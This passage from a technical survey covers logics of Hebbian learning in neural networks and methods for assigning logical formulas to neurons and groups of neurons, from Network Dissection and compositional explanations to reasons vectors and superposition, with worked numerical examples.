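| Prop(B) | {b, p} |
| Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B) | {b} |
| Reach of that set | {b, f} |
| Its intersection with Prop(A) | {b, f} |
| Union with B | {b, p, f} |
| Prop of the union | {b, p, f} |

The result contains f, which agrees with the direct calculation. If B is {p} instead, its activity never reaches b or f, so training on birds does not change what {p} propagates to.

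The alarm example shows why the outer Prop is needed. After the network is trained on "smoke and fire", the input "smoke and indoors" adds fire because it shares smoke with the trained pattern. The alarm isn't part of that pattern, and only the outer Prop switches it on.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof depends on a lemma about strong connections. If m connects to n and both belong to Prop(A), then after training the weight from m to n is so large that n fires whenever m does, whatever inhibition n receives. The number of updates was chosen to ensure this.

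When the trained network runs on B, no strengthened connection carries activity until a neuron of Prop(A) comes on. A neuron of Prop(A) that comes on in the lowest layer where this happens would therefore also have come on in the untrained network, so it belongs to Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B). By the lemma, every neuron of Prop(A) in a higher layer then comes on too, provided that a connection leads directly to it. The remaining neurons either lie outside Prop(A) or receive no activity through a strengthened connection. Their inputs arrive with the old weights, so the old Prop correctly determines which of them come on. Schultz Kisby and colleagues checked the main proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

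The theorem requires every neuron to connect directly to every neuron in all higher layers, which is a strong restriction. A "fully connected" network in the usual machine-learning sense only has connections from each layer to the next.

A network without shortcuts can violate the theorem. Let x connect to k with weight 0, and let k and y each connect to z with weight 1. The input {x, y} switches on z but not k, so training on it strengthens only the connection from y to z. After training, the input {x} still doesn't switch on z, but the formula predicts that it will, because z belongs to the trained pattern and is reachable from x through k. If we add the missing shortcut, a direct connection of weight 0 from x to z, the first update raises its weight to 1 and the prediction is correct. A connection of weight 0 can therefore affect what a network learns even though it doesn't affect what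 the network currently infers.

### No exception survives

The particular weights did not cause the loss of the penguin exception. Suppose that no neuron fires without input, and that a network infers φ from χ and ψ from φ. Then Prop(χ) contains all of φ's neurons, which are where the trained pattern Prop(φ) starts. Everything else in Prop(φ) is downstream of them so, by the theorem, repeated training on φ adds all of Prop(φ) to the input. The trained network therefore infers ψ from χ.

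Chaining fails in the untrained bird network, but repeated training on "bird" makes every chain through "bird" valid. The network then applies everything it inferred about birds to penguins, ostriches and every other kind of bird it recognises. This happens for any choice of weights in the networks the theorem covers.

### From the theorem to a logic

Schultz Kisby and colleagues use the theorem to eliminate [φ] from formulas. Their reduction axioms move [φ] inwards past "and", "not" and the other operators until it is in front of an atom, where it can be dropped. This turns every formula about the trained network into a formula about the untrained one.

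The axiom for propagation needs a correction. In terms of sets, it should restate the theorem. The paper instead prints it for the dual operator T, as

[φ]Tψ ↔ T([φ]ψ ∧ (Tφ ∨ K(Tφ ∨ T[φ]ψ)))

where K is the dual of Reach. Taking the dual of the theorem gives T¬φ in both places where the axiom has Tφ. The printed version is false of the bird network. If φ denotes {b} and ψ denotes {b, f}, the left side denotes {b, f} and the right side only {b}. With T¬φ, both sides denote {b, f}. The poster and the workshop slides have the same formula. The slip doesn't affect the theorem, and the completeness argument works with the corrected axiom. However, the paper explains in words what a Hebbian learner learns by reading the printed axiom, with "the agent found φ plausible in the first place" as one of the cases, and that explanation no longer applies.

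The paper describes its result as the first completeness theorem for any learning rule on neural networks. The theorem is conditional on having a complete set of axioms for Prop and Reach together; adding the reduction axioms to such a set gives a complete logic of repeated Hebbian learning. Leitgeb's theorem covers Prop alone. Schultz Kisby and colleagues list axioms for both operators but say that these may not be complete, because the two can interact. For example, every neuron in Prop(S) that receives its activation from S must be in Reach(S), and nobody has shown that this is the only kind of interaction that matters.

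### Single steps, stabilised rules and gradient descent

The networks must also have on/off neurons, and their weights grow without bound if training continues. Practical versions of Hebb's rule, such as Oja's rule, prevent this growth. In their conference talk, Schultz Kisby and colleagues named stabilised rules, single updates and backpropagation as future work. Schultz Kisby's curriculum vitae, which runs to autumn 2024, lists no later paper on any of them. A page on his website, *Open Problems I Like*, lists the complete logics of Oja's rule and of supervised learning by gradient descent as unsolved.

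Unlike Hebb's rule, backpropagation compares the output with a label and can lower weights as well as raise them. If the training data include penguins labeled "doesn't fly", correcting the errors on those pictures helps the network keep the exception. The result about chaining therefore doesn't carry over to backpropagation.

In *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training*, Leuştean and Macovei (2025) describe gradient-based training in logical terms, though without a comparable reduction theorem. They treat each training step as a deduction, using formulas that combine an action, such as "start", "train" or "stop", with a list of weights and biases. In their small example, the output is about 0.62, the target is 0.8 and the permitted error is 0.1. Because the error is too large, an axiom allows a step to a new configuration with updated weights. They prove completeness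 for the structures that satisfy their axioms, but the axioms simply state the training procedure, so one still has to calculate every update to find out what the network will infer after training. They also implemented the system in Lean, but the update function printed in the paper changes only the biases, not the weights.

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) describes backpropagation as a series of belief changes in networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Contraction gives up a belief, which adds models, and revision accepts a new belief. If training changes the condition for the flight neuron from "bird and not penguin" to "bird", the new condition has one more model, in which the animal is both a bird and a penguin. A contraction can add exactly that model.

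The description fits almost anything that training might do. Contractions can add any missing models one at a time, and a revision can then remove the unwanted ones, so a suitable series of these operations can turn any consistent set of beliefs into any other. Describing backpropagation this way doesn't help predict which beliefs it will change.

In *Semantics for Non-symbolic Computation*, Hornischer proposes a logic with formulas for single steps of backpropagation. A state consists of the current weights and the batches of data still to come, and a conditional φ → ψ means that if φ is observed now, ψ will be observed after the next update. For example, a formula could state that a network that classifies a certain penguin correctly will still do so after the next batch. To be valid, the formula must hold for all weights and all batches. A single batch of mislabelled penguins could make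 it false, so a useful guarantee would have to restrict the data.

### Could such a logic guarantee what a network learns?

Schultz Kisby and colleagues think that a complete logic would, in principle, make it possible to build a network for any consistent set of formulas, including formulas about training. In their example, the network must classify ψ as ρ and still do so after training on φ. They see AI alignment as largely a matter of building networks with such guarantees, but say the idea is at an early stage.

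The theorem already supports a more modest use. Given an on/off network with all the required connections, one can calculate what repeated training on φ would do and decide not to train. The theorem also shows that no network of this kind can infer that penguins are birds and that birds fly, and still conclude that penguins don't fly after repeated training on birds.

Schultz Kisby and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee about the fixed point doesn't cover the steps leading to it. Suppose a network has inputs a and q, a hidden neuron g and an output o, all with threshold 1. Input a connects to g with weight 1 and to o with weight 4; q connects to g with weight −1 and to o with weight −3; and g connects to o with weight −3. We train the network with a learning rate of 1 on {a}, which switches on g and o, and test it on {a, q}.

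| Updates on {a} | Sum at g, given {a, q} | Sum at o, given {a, q} | Output o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 | on |
| 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 | off |
| 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 | on |

The network activates o before training and at the fixed point, so it meets the requirement in the paper's example at both stages. After one update it does not activate o, so stopping training there would leave a network that violates the requirement.

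The guarantee also depends on the denotations staying the same. Kisby and colleagues wrote in 2022 that once a network updates, "we lose the interpretations of neurons", and they hoped that a complete dynamic logic would keep track of them. But the axiom [φ]p ↔ p holds because the semantics fixes the denotation of every atom before learning begins. If training led the penguin neuron to respond to puffins as well, the atom for penguins would still denote that neuron, and we could detect the change only by examining the trained network.

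## Finding formulas for single neurons in a trained network

In the bird network, neuron b stands for "bird" because we said so. Nobody has said what the neurons of a trained network stand for, so someone has to find out what they respond to. For single neurons, researchers usually do this in three steps:

1. Collect inputs that carry labels for a list of concepts, such as "water" or "blue". These concepts are the atoms.
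2. Choose a cut-off and count the neuron as on wherever its activation exceeds it.
3. Search the formulas built from the atoms for the one whose true cases best match the cases where the neuron is on.

Most of this work concerns convolutional neurons in image classifiers. Such a neuron does the same calculation at every position in an image, so it has a separate activation for each position. If every pixel has labels, "water" is true at the pixels that show water, and researchers can check whether the neuron is on at those pixels.

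### Intersection over union

The usual measure of how well a formula matches a neuron is intersection over union (IoU). It is the number of cases where the neuron is on and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. A perfect match scores 1, and a formula that is never true when the neuron is on scores 0.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) assigned the formula "(water or river) and not blue" to a neuron in a network that classifies scenes. To illustrate with invented numbers how such a formula can be chosen over others, suppose the neuron is on in 100 of 1,000 equally sized image regions.

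| Region shows | Regions | Neuron on |
|---|---|---|
| Water, blue | 60 | 5 |
| Water, not blue | 60 | 45 |
| River, blue | 20 | 3 |
| River, not blue | 30 | 27 |
| Neither water nor river | 830 | 20 |

The three formulas then have these scores:

| Formula | True | True and on | True or on | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 120 | 50 | 170 | 0.29 |
| water or river | 170 | 80 | 190 | 0.42 |
| (water or river) and not blue | 90 | 72 | 118 | 0.61 |

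Adding "or river" makes the formula cover 30 more regions where the neuron is on and 20 more where it is off. Adding "and not blue" excludes 72 regions where the neuron is off, but also 8 where it is on.

IoU ignores the cases where the neuron is off and the formula is false. This matters because most neurons are off most of the time under a high cut-off. A formula that is never true would match this neuron in 900 of the 1,000 regions, but its IoU would be 0.

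### A proposition for each neuron

This procedure reverses the assignment in the bird network, where a formula denoted a set of neurons. Here a formula denotes the set of inputs, or image positions, at which it is true, and the search assigns a formula to a neuron. The neuron then stands for a proposition, as it did for McCulloch and Pitts, but they could derive the proposition from the wiring, while this procedure estimates it from a sample of inputs.

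As with sets of network states, the connectives keep their usual meanings, but propagation has no starting point. Many neurons may respond to water, so finding one that does doesn't tell us which set of neurons to switch on for "water".

*Neural Networks and Denotation* (Allen and colleagues, 2021) uses "denote" in this reversed sense, for the property that a neuron picks out. Allen and colleagues train a second model, the observer, to predict properties of the input from the first network's state, and find that individual neurons denote some of these properties.

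### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched neurons with single concepts. They merged several labelled image collections into Broden, which covers more than a thousand concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. They set each neuron's cut-off to the value its activation exceeded at 0.5% of positions. They then computed the neuron's IoU with every concept and called it a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is low, but they report that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged.

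To check the labels, human raters looked at the image patches that most activated each neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The comparison covered neurons for which raters had agreed with a description written by a person. In the highest convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few concepts for the simple patterns found there.

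A second experiment tested whether single neurons are easier to interpret than random weighted mixtures of neurons, since earlier work had suggested they are not. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it afterwards classifies images exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Since the concepts, the cut-off and the search were the same, chance matches can't account for most of the original detectors.

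A training technique can also raise a network's accuracy while making it less interpretable. Batch normalization, which rescales activations, slightly raised AlexNet's accuracy but significantly reduced the number of detectors.

### Compositional explanations

Mu and Andreas extended the search from single concepts to formulas. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, using 1,105 concepts from Broden and the same 0.5% cut-off. There are too many formulas to test them all, so they used beam search. It starts with the best single concepts, combines each with other concepts using "and", "or" and "not", keeps the ten best results and repeats.

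The mean IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula scored 0.17; it included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields. The neuron apparently responds to sports grounds in general.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic.

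These formulas are far from exact. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) tested formulas of up to three concepts in the same network. On average, the formula was true at 15% of the positions where the neuron was on, and the neuron was on at 18% of the positions where the formula was true. That 18% is 36 times the neuron's overall rate of 0.5%. A formula can therefore be a good clue to what activates a neuron even when it is too inaccurate to replace the neuron.

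Mu and Andreas also studied a network that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The atoms here recorded whether a common word or a part of speech occurred in either sentence, and how many words the sentences shared. A neuron counted as on if its activation was above 0. Many neurons matched crude rules: one neuron's formula, whose first atom was that "nobody" occurs in the hypothesis, scored 0.465.

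The scene classifier was more accurate on inputs that activated neurons with high IoU scores (correlation 0.31), but the sentence network was less accurate on such inputs (correlation −0.60). Mu and Andreas explain that a rule about single words is too simple for the sentence task, so a neuron that fits one well has probably learned a shortcut.

They then used the formulas to choose edits that would mislead the networks. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributed to the classification "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the output to "grotto". In the sentence network, changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" changed the output from entailment to contradiction, although the correct answer was neither.

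### How a longer formula can fit by chance

Raising the maximum formula length leaves all the shorter formulas available, so the best attainable IoU can't fall. The rise from 0.059 to 0.099 therefore isn't in itself evidence that neurons compute compound concepts. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can artificially raise IoU.

Suppose a neuron is on for 10 of 1,000 inputs, chosen at random, and there are 1,000 concepts, each true of 10 random inputs. About four of the concepts will share two inputs with the neuron. One of these scores 2/18 = 0.11. If these concepts each share different inputs with the neuron, joining two of them with "or" gives 4/26 = 0.15, and joining three gives 6/34 = 0.18. The score keeps rising even though the concepts are unrelated to the neuron. On 1,000 new inputs, the formula with three concepts would score less than 0.01 on average.

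Real searches have many more candidates. With 1,198 concepts and the connectives "and", "or" and "and not", there are about 15 billion ways to write a formula with three concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives an algorithm that always finds the best of these. It calculates bounds on the score that each partial formula could reach when extended, and discards any formula that can't beat the best score already guaranteed. In the hardest setting, this took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

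Beam search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The best formula usually scored only slightly higher. Where the two methods disagreed in ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077. But formulas with similar scores can differ in meaning. For one neuron, "(table or sink) and white" scored 0.036, and "(white and table) or sink" scored 0.040. The second formula also covers sinks that aren't white.

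Two formulas can also have the same score because they are true of the same images in the sample. For another neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", while the optimal algorithm returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". The sample included flowers in dining rooms but no ball pits in dining rooms, so there was no evidence for excluding the ball pits. Deciding which formula is right would require an image of a ball pit in a dining room.

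Even an optimal search can return a formula that fits by chance, because it picks the best match in the sample. One control is to shuffle the activations between images and repeat the search with the same concepts, formula length and cut-off. Each image's activations should move as a block, because neighbouring pixels tend to be on together and shuffling them individually would make the chance score too low. Another control is to fix the formula and score it on inputs that the search didn't use.

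### The choice of cut-off

The chance score also depends on how often the neuron is on. If a neuron is on in a share *a* of cases and an unrelated formula is true in a share *c*, the expected IoU is roughly *ac* / (*a* + *c* − *ac*). When *c* = 0.4, this is 0.005 for *a* = 0.005 and 0.25 for *a* = 0.4. A formula that is always true has an IoU of exactly *a*.

This explains why one neuron in the sentence network had a higher IoU (0.586) than the "nobody" neuron, even though Mu and Andreas list it as one that their concepts don't explain well. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes a few words from the hypothesis, so it is probably true of most sentence pairs.

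La Rosa and colleagues replaced the single cut-off with five activation ranges, which they found by clustering each neuron's non-zero activations, and searched for a separate formula in each range. They also ran the search on untrained networks, where it returned formulas such as "black or blue or grey" for every range. They call these default labels and found that they were common at low activations in the trained ResNet-18.

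| Activation range | Mean IoU | Neurons with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The least informative formulas have the highest IoU scores, so scores for different ranges can't be compared without a baseline. The untrained network provides one. If a range gets the same kind of formula before and after training, the formula isn't evidence of anything the network has learned.

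Moving the cut-off also changes which concepts best match a neuron. When La Rosa and colleagues lowered it from the top 0.5% of activations, the search returned more colours and fewer objects. One neuron matched streets in every activation range, in more specific settings as its activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. They subjectively judged that about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts across all the ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found in the top range. What a neuron stands for therefore depends on the range, and a formula that holds at only one cut-off deserves less trust.

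### Concept induction and new images

Pascal Hitzler's group uses another kind of search, concept induction. Given positive examples, negative examples and a knowledge base, it looks for a description-logic expression that fits the positive examples and not the negative ones. Giordano and Theseider Dupré's work on typicality also uses a description logic.

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues applied concept induction to a layer of 64 neurons in a network trained on ten kinds of scene (*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, 2023). For each neuron, the positive examples were images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples were images that activated it to at most 20%. The knowledge base was a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. Their search program, ECII, can handle that many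 classes because it calls a logical reasoner only once, rather than for every candidate formula (*Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, 2018).

Dalal and colleagues treated each label as a hypothesis. They searched Google Images for the label, gave the pictures to the network and confirmed the label if at least 80% of the pictures activated the neuron to 80% of its earlier maximum. Twenty labels passed. The table gives five of the results, where "coverage" is the share of the original examples that the label classified correctly.

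| Neuron | Label | Coverage | Activated by images of the label | Activated by other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 48 | road | 0.984 | 100% | 73.9% |
| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 46 | casserole | 0.999 | 45.2% | 36.4% |
| 58 | plank and casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |

Coverage was above 0.96 for every active neuron, so it didn't separate good labels from bad ones. Unlike IoU, coverage also counts the negative images for which a label is false. With 5 positive and 995 negative images, a label that is true of no image would have a coverage of 0.995. Coverage also leaves out images between the two cut-offs.

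The new images showed that "plank and casserole" was a poor label. But the rule for confirming a label doesn't use the last column, so "central reservation" was confirmed even though 85% of the other pictures also activated the neuron. "Crosswalk" has much better support because its two percentages are far apart. Dalal and colleagues kept a fifth of the new images to test this difference statistically.

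### Concepts that aren't on the list

A search can't return a concept that nobody has labelled. In ResNet-18, one neuron got the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape". Mu and Andreas looked at the images and concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A disjunction of apparently unrelated things can therefore mean either that a neuron is polysemantic or that the label set lacks the right concept.

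Dalal and colleagues link each image to the hierarchy of two million classes through the names of the objects annotated in that image, so a visual pattern that no annotator named is still missing. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) criticises earlier concept induction for identifying the objects a neuron responds to but not the visual properties that drive it. Its method builds a knowledge base from measurements of image patches and applies concept induction at three depths of the network.

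In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user choose any list of concepts and used a second network to mark where each appears. One neuron in a scene classifier seemed to respond to shop windows, but the nearest available label was "trade name". When they added the missing concepts, the search used them and the IoU rose.

They also showed that the formulas can be irrelevant to a network's task when the labelled images don't suit it. For a classifier of bird species, they used a standard set of labelled scenes. The best-matching concepts for the highest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Something in those pictures did activate the neurons, but classifying birds doesn't involve pool tables. When 100 people rated the relevance of the formulas on a scale from 1 to 5, those from the scene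 images averaged 1.51 and those from bird images with suitable concepts averaged 4.30.

Automatic labels have their own errors. The second network, for example, often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. For the highest activations in a scene classifier, human and automatic annotations led to the same label in only 56% of cases, though some disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player". Changing the source of the labels therefore helps check whether a formula describes the neuron or only the annotations.

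### Neurons in language models

La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal algorithm covers convolutional networks, and they leave transformers for future work. Text is also harder for the algorithm because its bounds are tightest where a position carries exactly one label, and Mu and Andreas's sentence data has few or no such positions.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) describes neurons of a language model in words instead of searching for formulas. One neuron fires on "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of a clause, but not at clause boundaries. It fires on 88.4% of 512,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A formula true of every token would therefore have an IoU of 0.884 with this neuron, while the formula "and" OR "but" OR "also" would score far lower, however reliably those words activate it. For a neuron that fires nearly all the time, it makes more sense to look for a formula that matches the tokens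 on which it doesn't fire.

### A match doesn't show that the network uses the neuron

A neuron could match "water" perfectly and have no effect on the output, for example if all its outgoing weights were zero. Mu and Andreas caution against treating their formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept, and against concluding that a network lacks a concept because no formula for it was found.

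The neurons studied are in the last hidden layer, so each one's direct contribution to the output can be read from its weights. One neuron in the sentence network has a weight of −0.046 to "entailment" and 0.040 to "contradiction", a difference of 0.086. At an activation of 30, which is typical of its strongest examples, it raises the contradiction score relative to the entailment score by 30 × 0.086 = 2.58, which multiplies the odds of contradiction over entailment by about 13.

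The same neuron also shows why a neuron's effect differs from that of its formula. The main part of its formula requires "man" in the premise and not in the hypothesis. One example that strongly activates the neuron has "a guy" in the premise and "a woman" in the hypothesis. The formula is false of this pair, but the neuron still pushes the network towards predicting contradiction.

Edits to the input are weaker evidence of a neuron's effect on the output than weights are, because an edit can change the output through any neuron. Colouring the water blue had the same effect on several other networks trained on the same scenes, so the effect doesn't depend on the particular neuron whose formula suggested the edit. Mu and Andreas take the shared effect as a sign of a bias in the training data.

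Testing the neuron itself requires changing its activation without changing the input. La Rosa and colleagues did this by masking whole ranges of activations. Masking the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of the network's classifications. Masking the lowest of the five ranges, where nearly all formulas were default labels, changed 9.7%, so activations without an informative formula can affect classifications almost as much as those with one.

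*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test on six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are involved in predictions about the article "an". Removing all six substantially changed the network's next-token predictions. The experiment shows that the six matter together, but not what each contributes.

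## Finding formulas for groups of neurons in a trained network

Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they fit no single concept. Elhage and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that such neurons become more common in the later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. In transformer language models, neurons in the first layer are often extremely polysemantic. A single layer can contain both polysemantic neurons and neurons with one clear meaning. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Hinton considered neurons that respond to several features as early as 1981.

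*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. If "city" denotes only this neuron, "city" is true of the network's state whenever the text contains a date. A formula search like those in the previous section might return "city or date or …", which fits the neuron but leaves "city" without a neuron of its own. Splitting the neuron's activation into ranges may help, since *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes findings that a neuron's concepts occupy largely separate ranges. But the neuron has only one activation at a time, so when a text mentions both a city and a date, the activation can't lie in two separate ranges.

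The inputs that activate a neuron most are weak evidence of what it represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which the top examples for random mixtures of neurons looked coherent about as often as those for trained neurons. Bau and colleagues, by contrast, found far fewer concept detectors among random mixtures. Their test was stricter, because it required a match with a labelled concept rather than a common theme in a few top examples.

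### Neurons as reasons

A group of neurons can have a clear meaning even if none of its members does. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) treats each neuron as a reason for or against propositions, and a group as the sum of its members' reasons. One reason can support several propositions to different degrees. For example, black clouds support both "it will rain" and "the party will be cancelled".

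A possible world is an input with its label, and a proposition is a set of worlds. A neuron's reasons vector, x, lists its activation in each world. The method starts from a prior probability b(w) for each world w and uses x to update it. The new probability of a proposition A is:

(b ∗ x)(A) = [sum of e^x(w) · b(w) over the worlds in A] / [the same sum over all worlds]

The strength with which x supports A is half the logarithm of the change in A's odds:

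D(x, A) = ½ ln [(new odds of A) / (prior odds of A)]

A positive strength supports A and a negative one counts against it. Hornischer and Leitgeb give the example of a neuron that supports "the image shows a 3" with strength 2.36. This multiplies the odds by e^4.72, or about 112, which raises a probability of 10% to about 93%.

For a smaller case, take four equally likely worlds and two neurons, u and v.

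| World | Bird? | Flies? | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | yes | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Penguin | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bat | no | yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stone | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For u, the two birds contribute e² + e ≈ 10.11 and the other two worlds contribute e + 1 ≈ 3.72. The odds of "bird" rise from 1 to 2.72, and the strength is half the logarithm of 2.72, which is 0.5. The other strengths follow in the same way.

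| Proposition | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| flies | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| bird and flies | 0.62 | −0.15 | 0.43 |

Neuron u supports "bird" and "flies" equally, so it is polysemantic. Neuron v supports "bird" and counts against "flies". Together they support "bird" and are neutral about "flies".

The strength for "not A" is always minus the strength for A, but the strength for "A and B" has to be calculated from the whole vector. The last row also shows that strengths don't always add up, since 0.62 − 0.15 is 0.47 but the group's strength is 0.43.

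Hornischer and Leitgeb also give a purely logical reading, in which a neuron represents the set of worlds where its activation is positive. Here u represents "bird or flies", v represents "bird and not flies", and the group represents "bird", which is neither the union nor the intersection of the other two sets. The two readings can differ. For example, adding 1 to all of v's activations changes none of its strengths, but adds the robin and the stone to the set it represents on the logical reading.

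### What adding the vectors assumes

The theory compares reasons to physical forces, which combine by addition. Applied to a group of neurons, this assumes that the network adds their activations. Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives u with weight 1 and v with weight −1. Its input is u − v, which is 2 for the robin and the bat and 0 for the penguin and the stone. The pair supports "bird", but the next neuron uses it to detect "flies". The method still interprets the next neuron correctly, because it records that neuron's own activations, so only the interpretation of the pair depends on the assumption.

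Addition also counts duplicates twice. If the network contains an exact copy of u, the two neurons together support "bird" with strength 1 instead of 0.5, although the copy carries no new information.

Hornischer and Leitgeb justify the sum with a theorem of the theory, which they describe as making the group's update a convex combination, or weighted average, of the individual updates, but the update formula doesn't have this property. In the example, u lowers the probability of the bat from 0.25 to 0.20 and v lowers it to 0.07, but their sum lowers it to 0.06, which is below both values and so can't be a weighted average of them. The formula does guarantee that updating on u and then on v gives the same result as updating once on u + v.

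### Testing the reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb first tested the method on LeNet, an early type of convolutional network, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. They used 1,024 labelled images from the test set as worlds. The strengths were low in early layers and higher in later ones, and each output neuron strongly supported its own digit and counted against the others.

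They then changed the activations of 20 of the 128 neurons in the last hidden layer. To move a prediction away from the correct digit, they chose the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against that digit and set each to m − 3a, where a is the neuron's current activation and m is its mean activation. For example, a neuron with a mean of 0.5 and an activation of −2 is set to 6.5. The prediction changed every time for every digit except 1.

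Changing a prediction to a chosen digit is harder. They took the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the target digit and set each to m − 5a. This succeeded about 60% of the time for every digit except 3, 4 and 9. Switching the prediction to another digit at random would hit the target about 11% of the time.

These results support the strengths of individual neurons but don't test the sum, because Hornischer and Leitgeb chose the 20 neurons one by one and never used the group's combined vector. The new activations can also be far from any that the network normally produces. Changing 20 randomly chosen neurons in the same way would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the change, but Hornischer and Leitgeb report no such comparison.

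Hornischer and Leitgeb next looked for sentiment in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The "neurons" were the 896 entries of the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer adds to. The worlds were 1,024 prompts containing excerpts from film reviews. The two propositions were the set of the 25 most positive excerpts and the set of the 25 most negative, as ranked by a separate program. They then asked the network to classify 500 other excerpts as "a) positive" or "b) negative", and it was 91.2% accurate.

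Where the network had correctly answered "positive", the researchers changed ten entries in the last layer, the five that most strongly supported positivity and the five that counted most against it. This reversed 97.9% of the answers. A similar change reversed 98.6% of correct "negative" answers. The last layer feeds directly into the output, so such a change could favour one answer letter without affecting sentiment in general. A test with free text partly addresses this concern. Across 100 attempts, similar changes made the network's text about the film *Titanic* measurably more positive or more negative.

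### Training for better reasons

The training loss can also include reasons. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained LeNet with an added loss term that falls as each output neuron supports its own digit more strongly. Accuracy stayed above 99%. They then attacked the network with small changes to the images that were calculated to cause errors.

| Size of the attack | Accuracy with reasons training | Accuracy without |
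|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 78.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.25 | 44.6% | 27.1% |

Good reasons may not be enough to make a network robust. A second version of the loss rewards an output neuron for having a vector similar to the ideal one, which is 1 in the worlds that show its digit and 0 elsewhere. With this loss, interventions moved predictions to the chosen digit well over 90% of the time for every digit except 2, but robustness didn't improve.

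To study fairness, Hornischer and Leitgeb trained networks on Alabama census data to predict whether a person earns more than $25,000 or $50,000. They compared how strongly the output neuron supported a positive prediction among men and among women, and trained some networks to reduce the difference. At the lower threshold, the difference shrank, as expected given that the training targeted it, and the networks predicted income as well as before. At the higher threshold, there was no difference to remove, but the training improved another standard fairness measure, disparate impact.

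### Directions in place of neurons

In the four-world example, u + v separates birds from everything else, and u − v does the same for fliers. Both are weighted sums of neurons, which researchers call directions in activation space. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls a feature distributed if it corresponds to such a direction rather than to one neuron. A direction can therefore serve as the denotation of an atom, and the weighted sum gives the degree to which the atom is true of a state.

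Neurons u and v are polysemantic, although together they represent only two concepts. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has neurons, and showing this requires finding all those features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition, because features can be orthogonal to one another without aligning with individual neurons.

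As an example of superposition, suppose two neurons represent three concepts by directions 120 degrees apart: bird = (1, 0), date = (−0.5, 0.87) and city = (−0.5, −0.87). The state is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, and a concept's score is the dot product of the state and the concept's direction.

| Present | State | Bird score | Date score | City score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
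| bird | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| bird and date | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.25, the scores are correct for any one or two of the concepts. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the state is the same as when none are present. Superposition therefore depends on few concepts being present at once and on the network tolerating some interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* infers that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical features may need directions with less interference.

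### Sparse autoencoders

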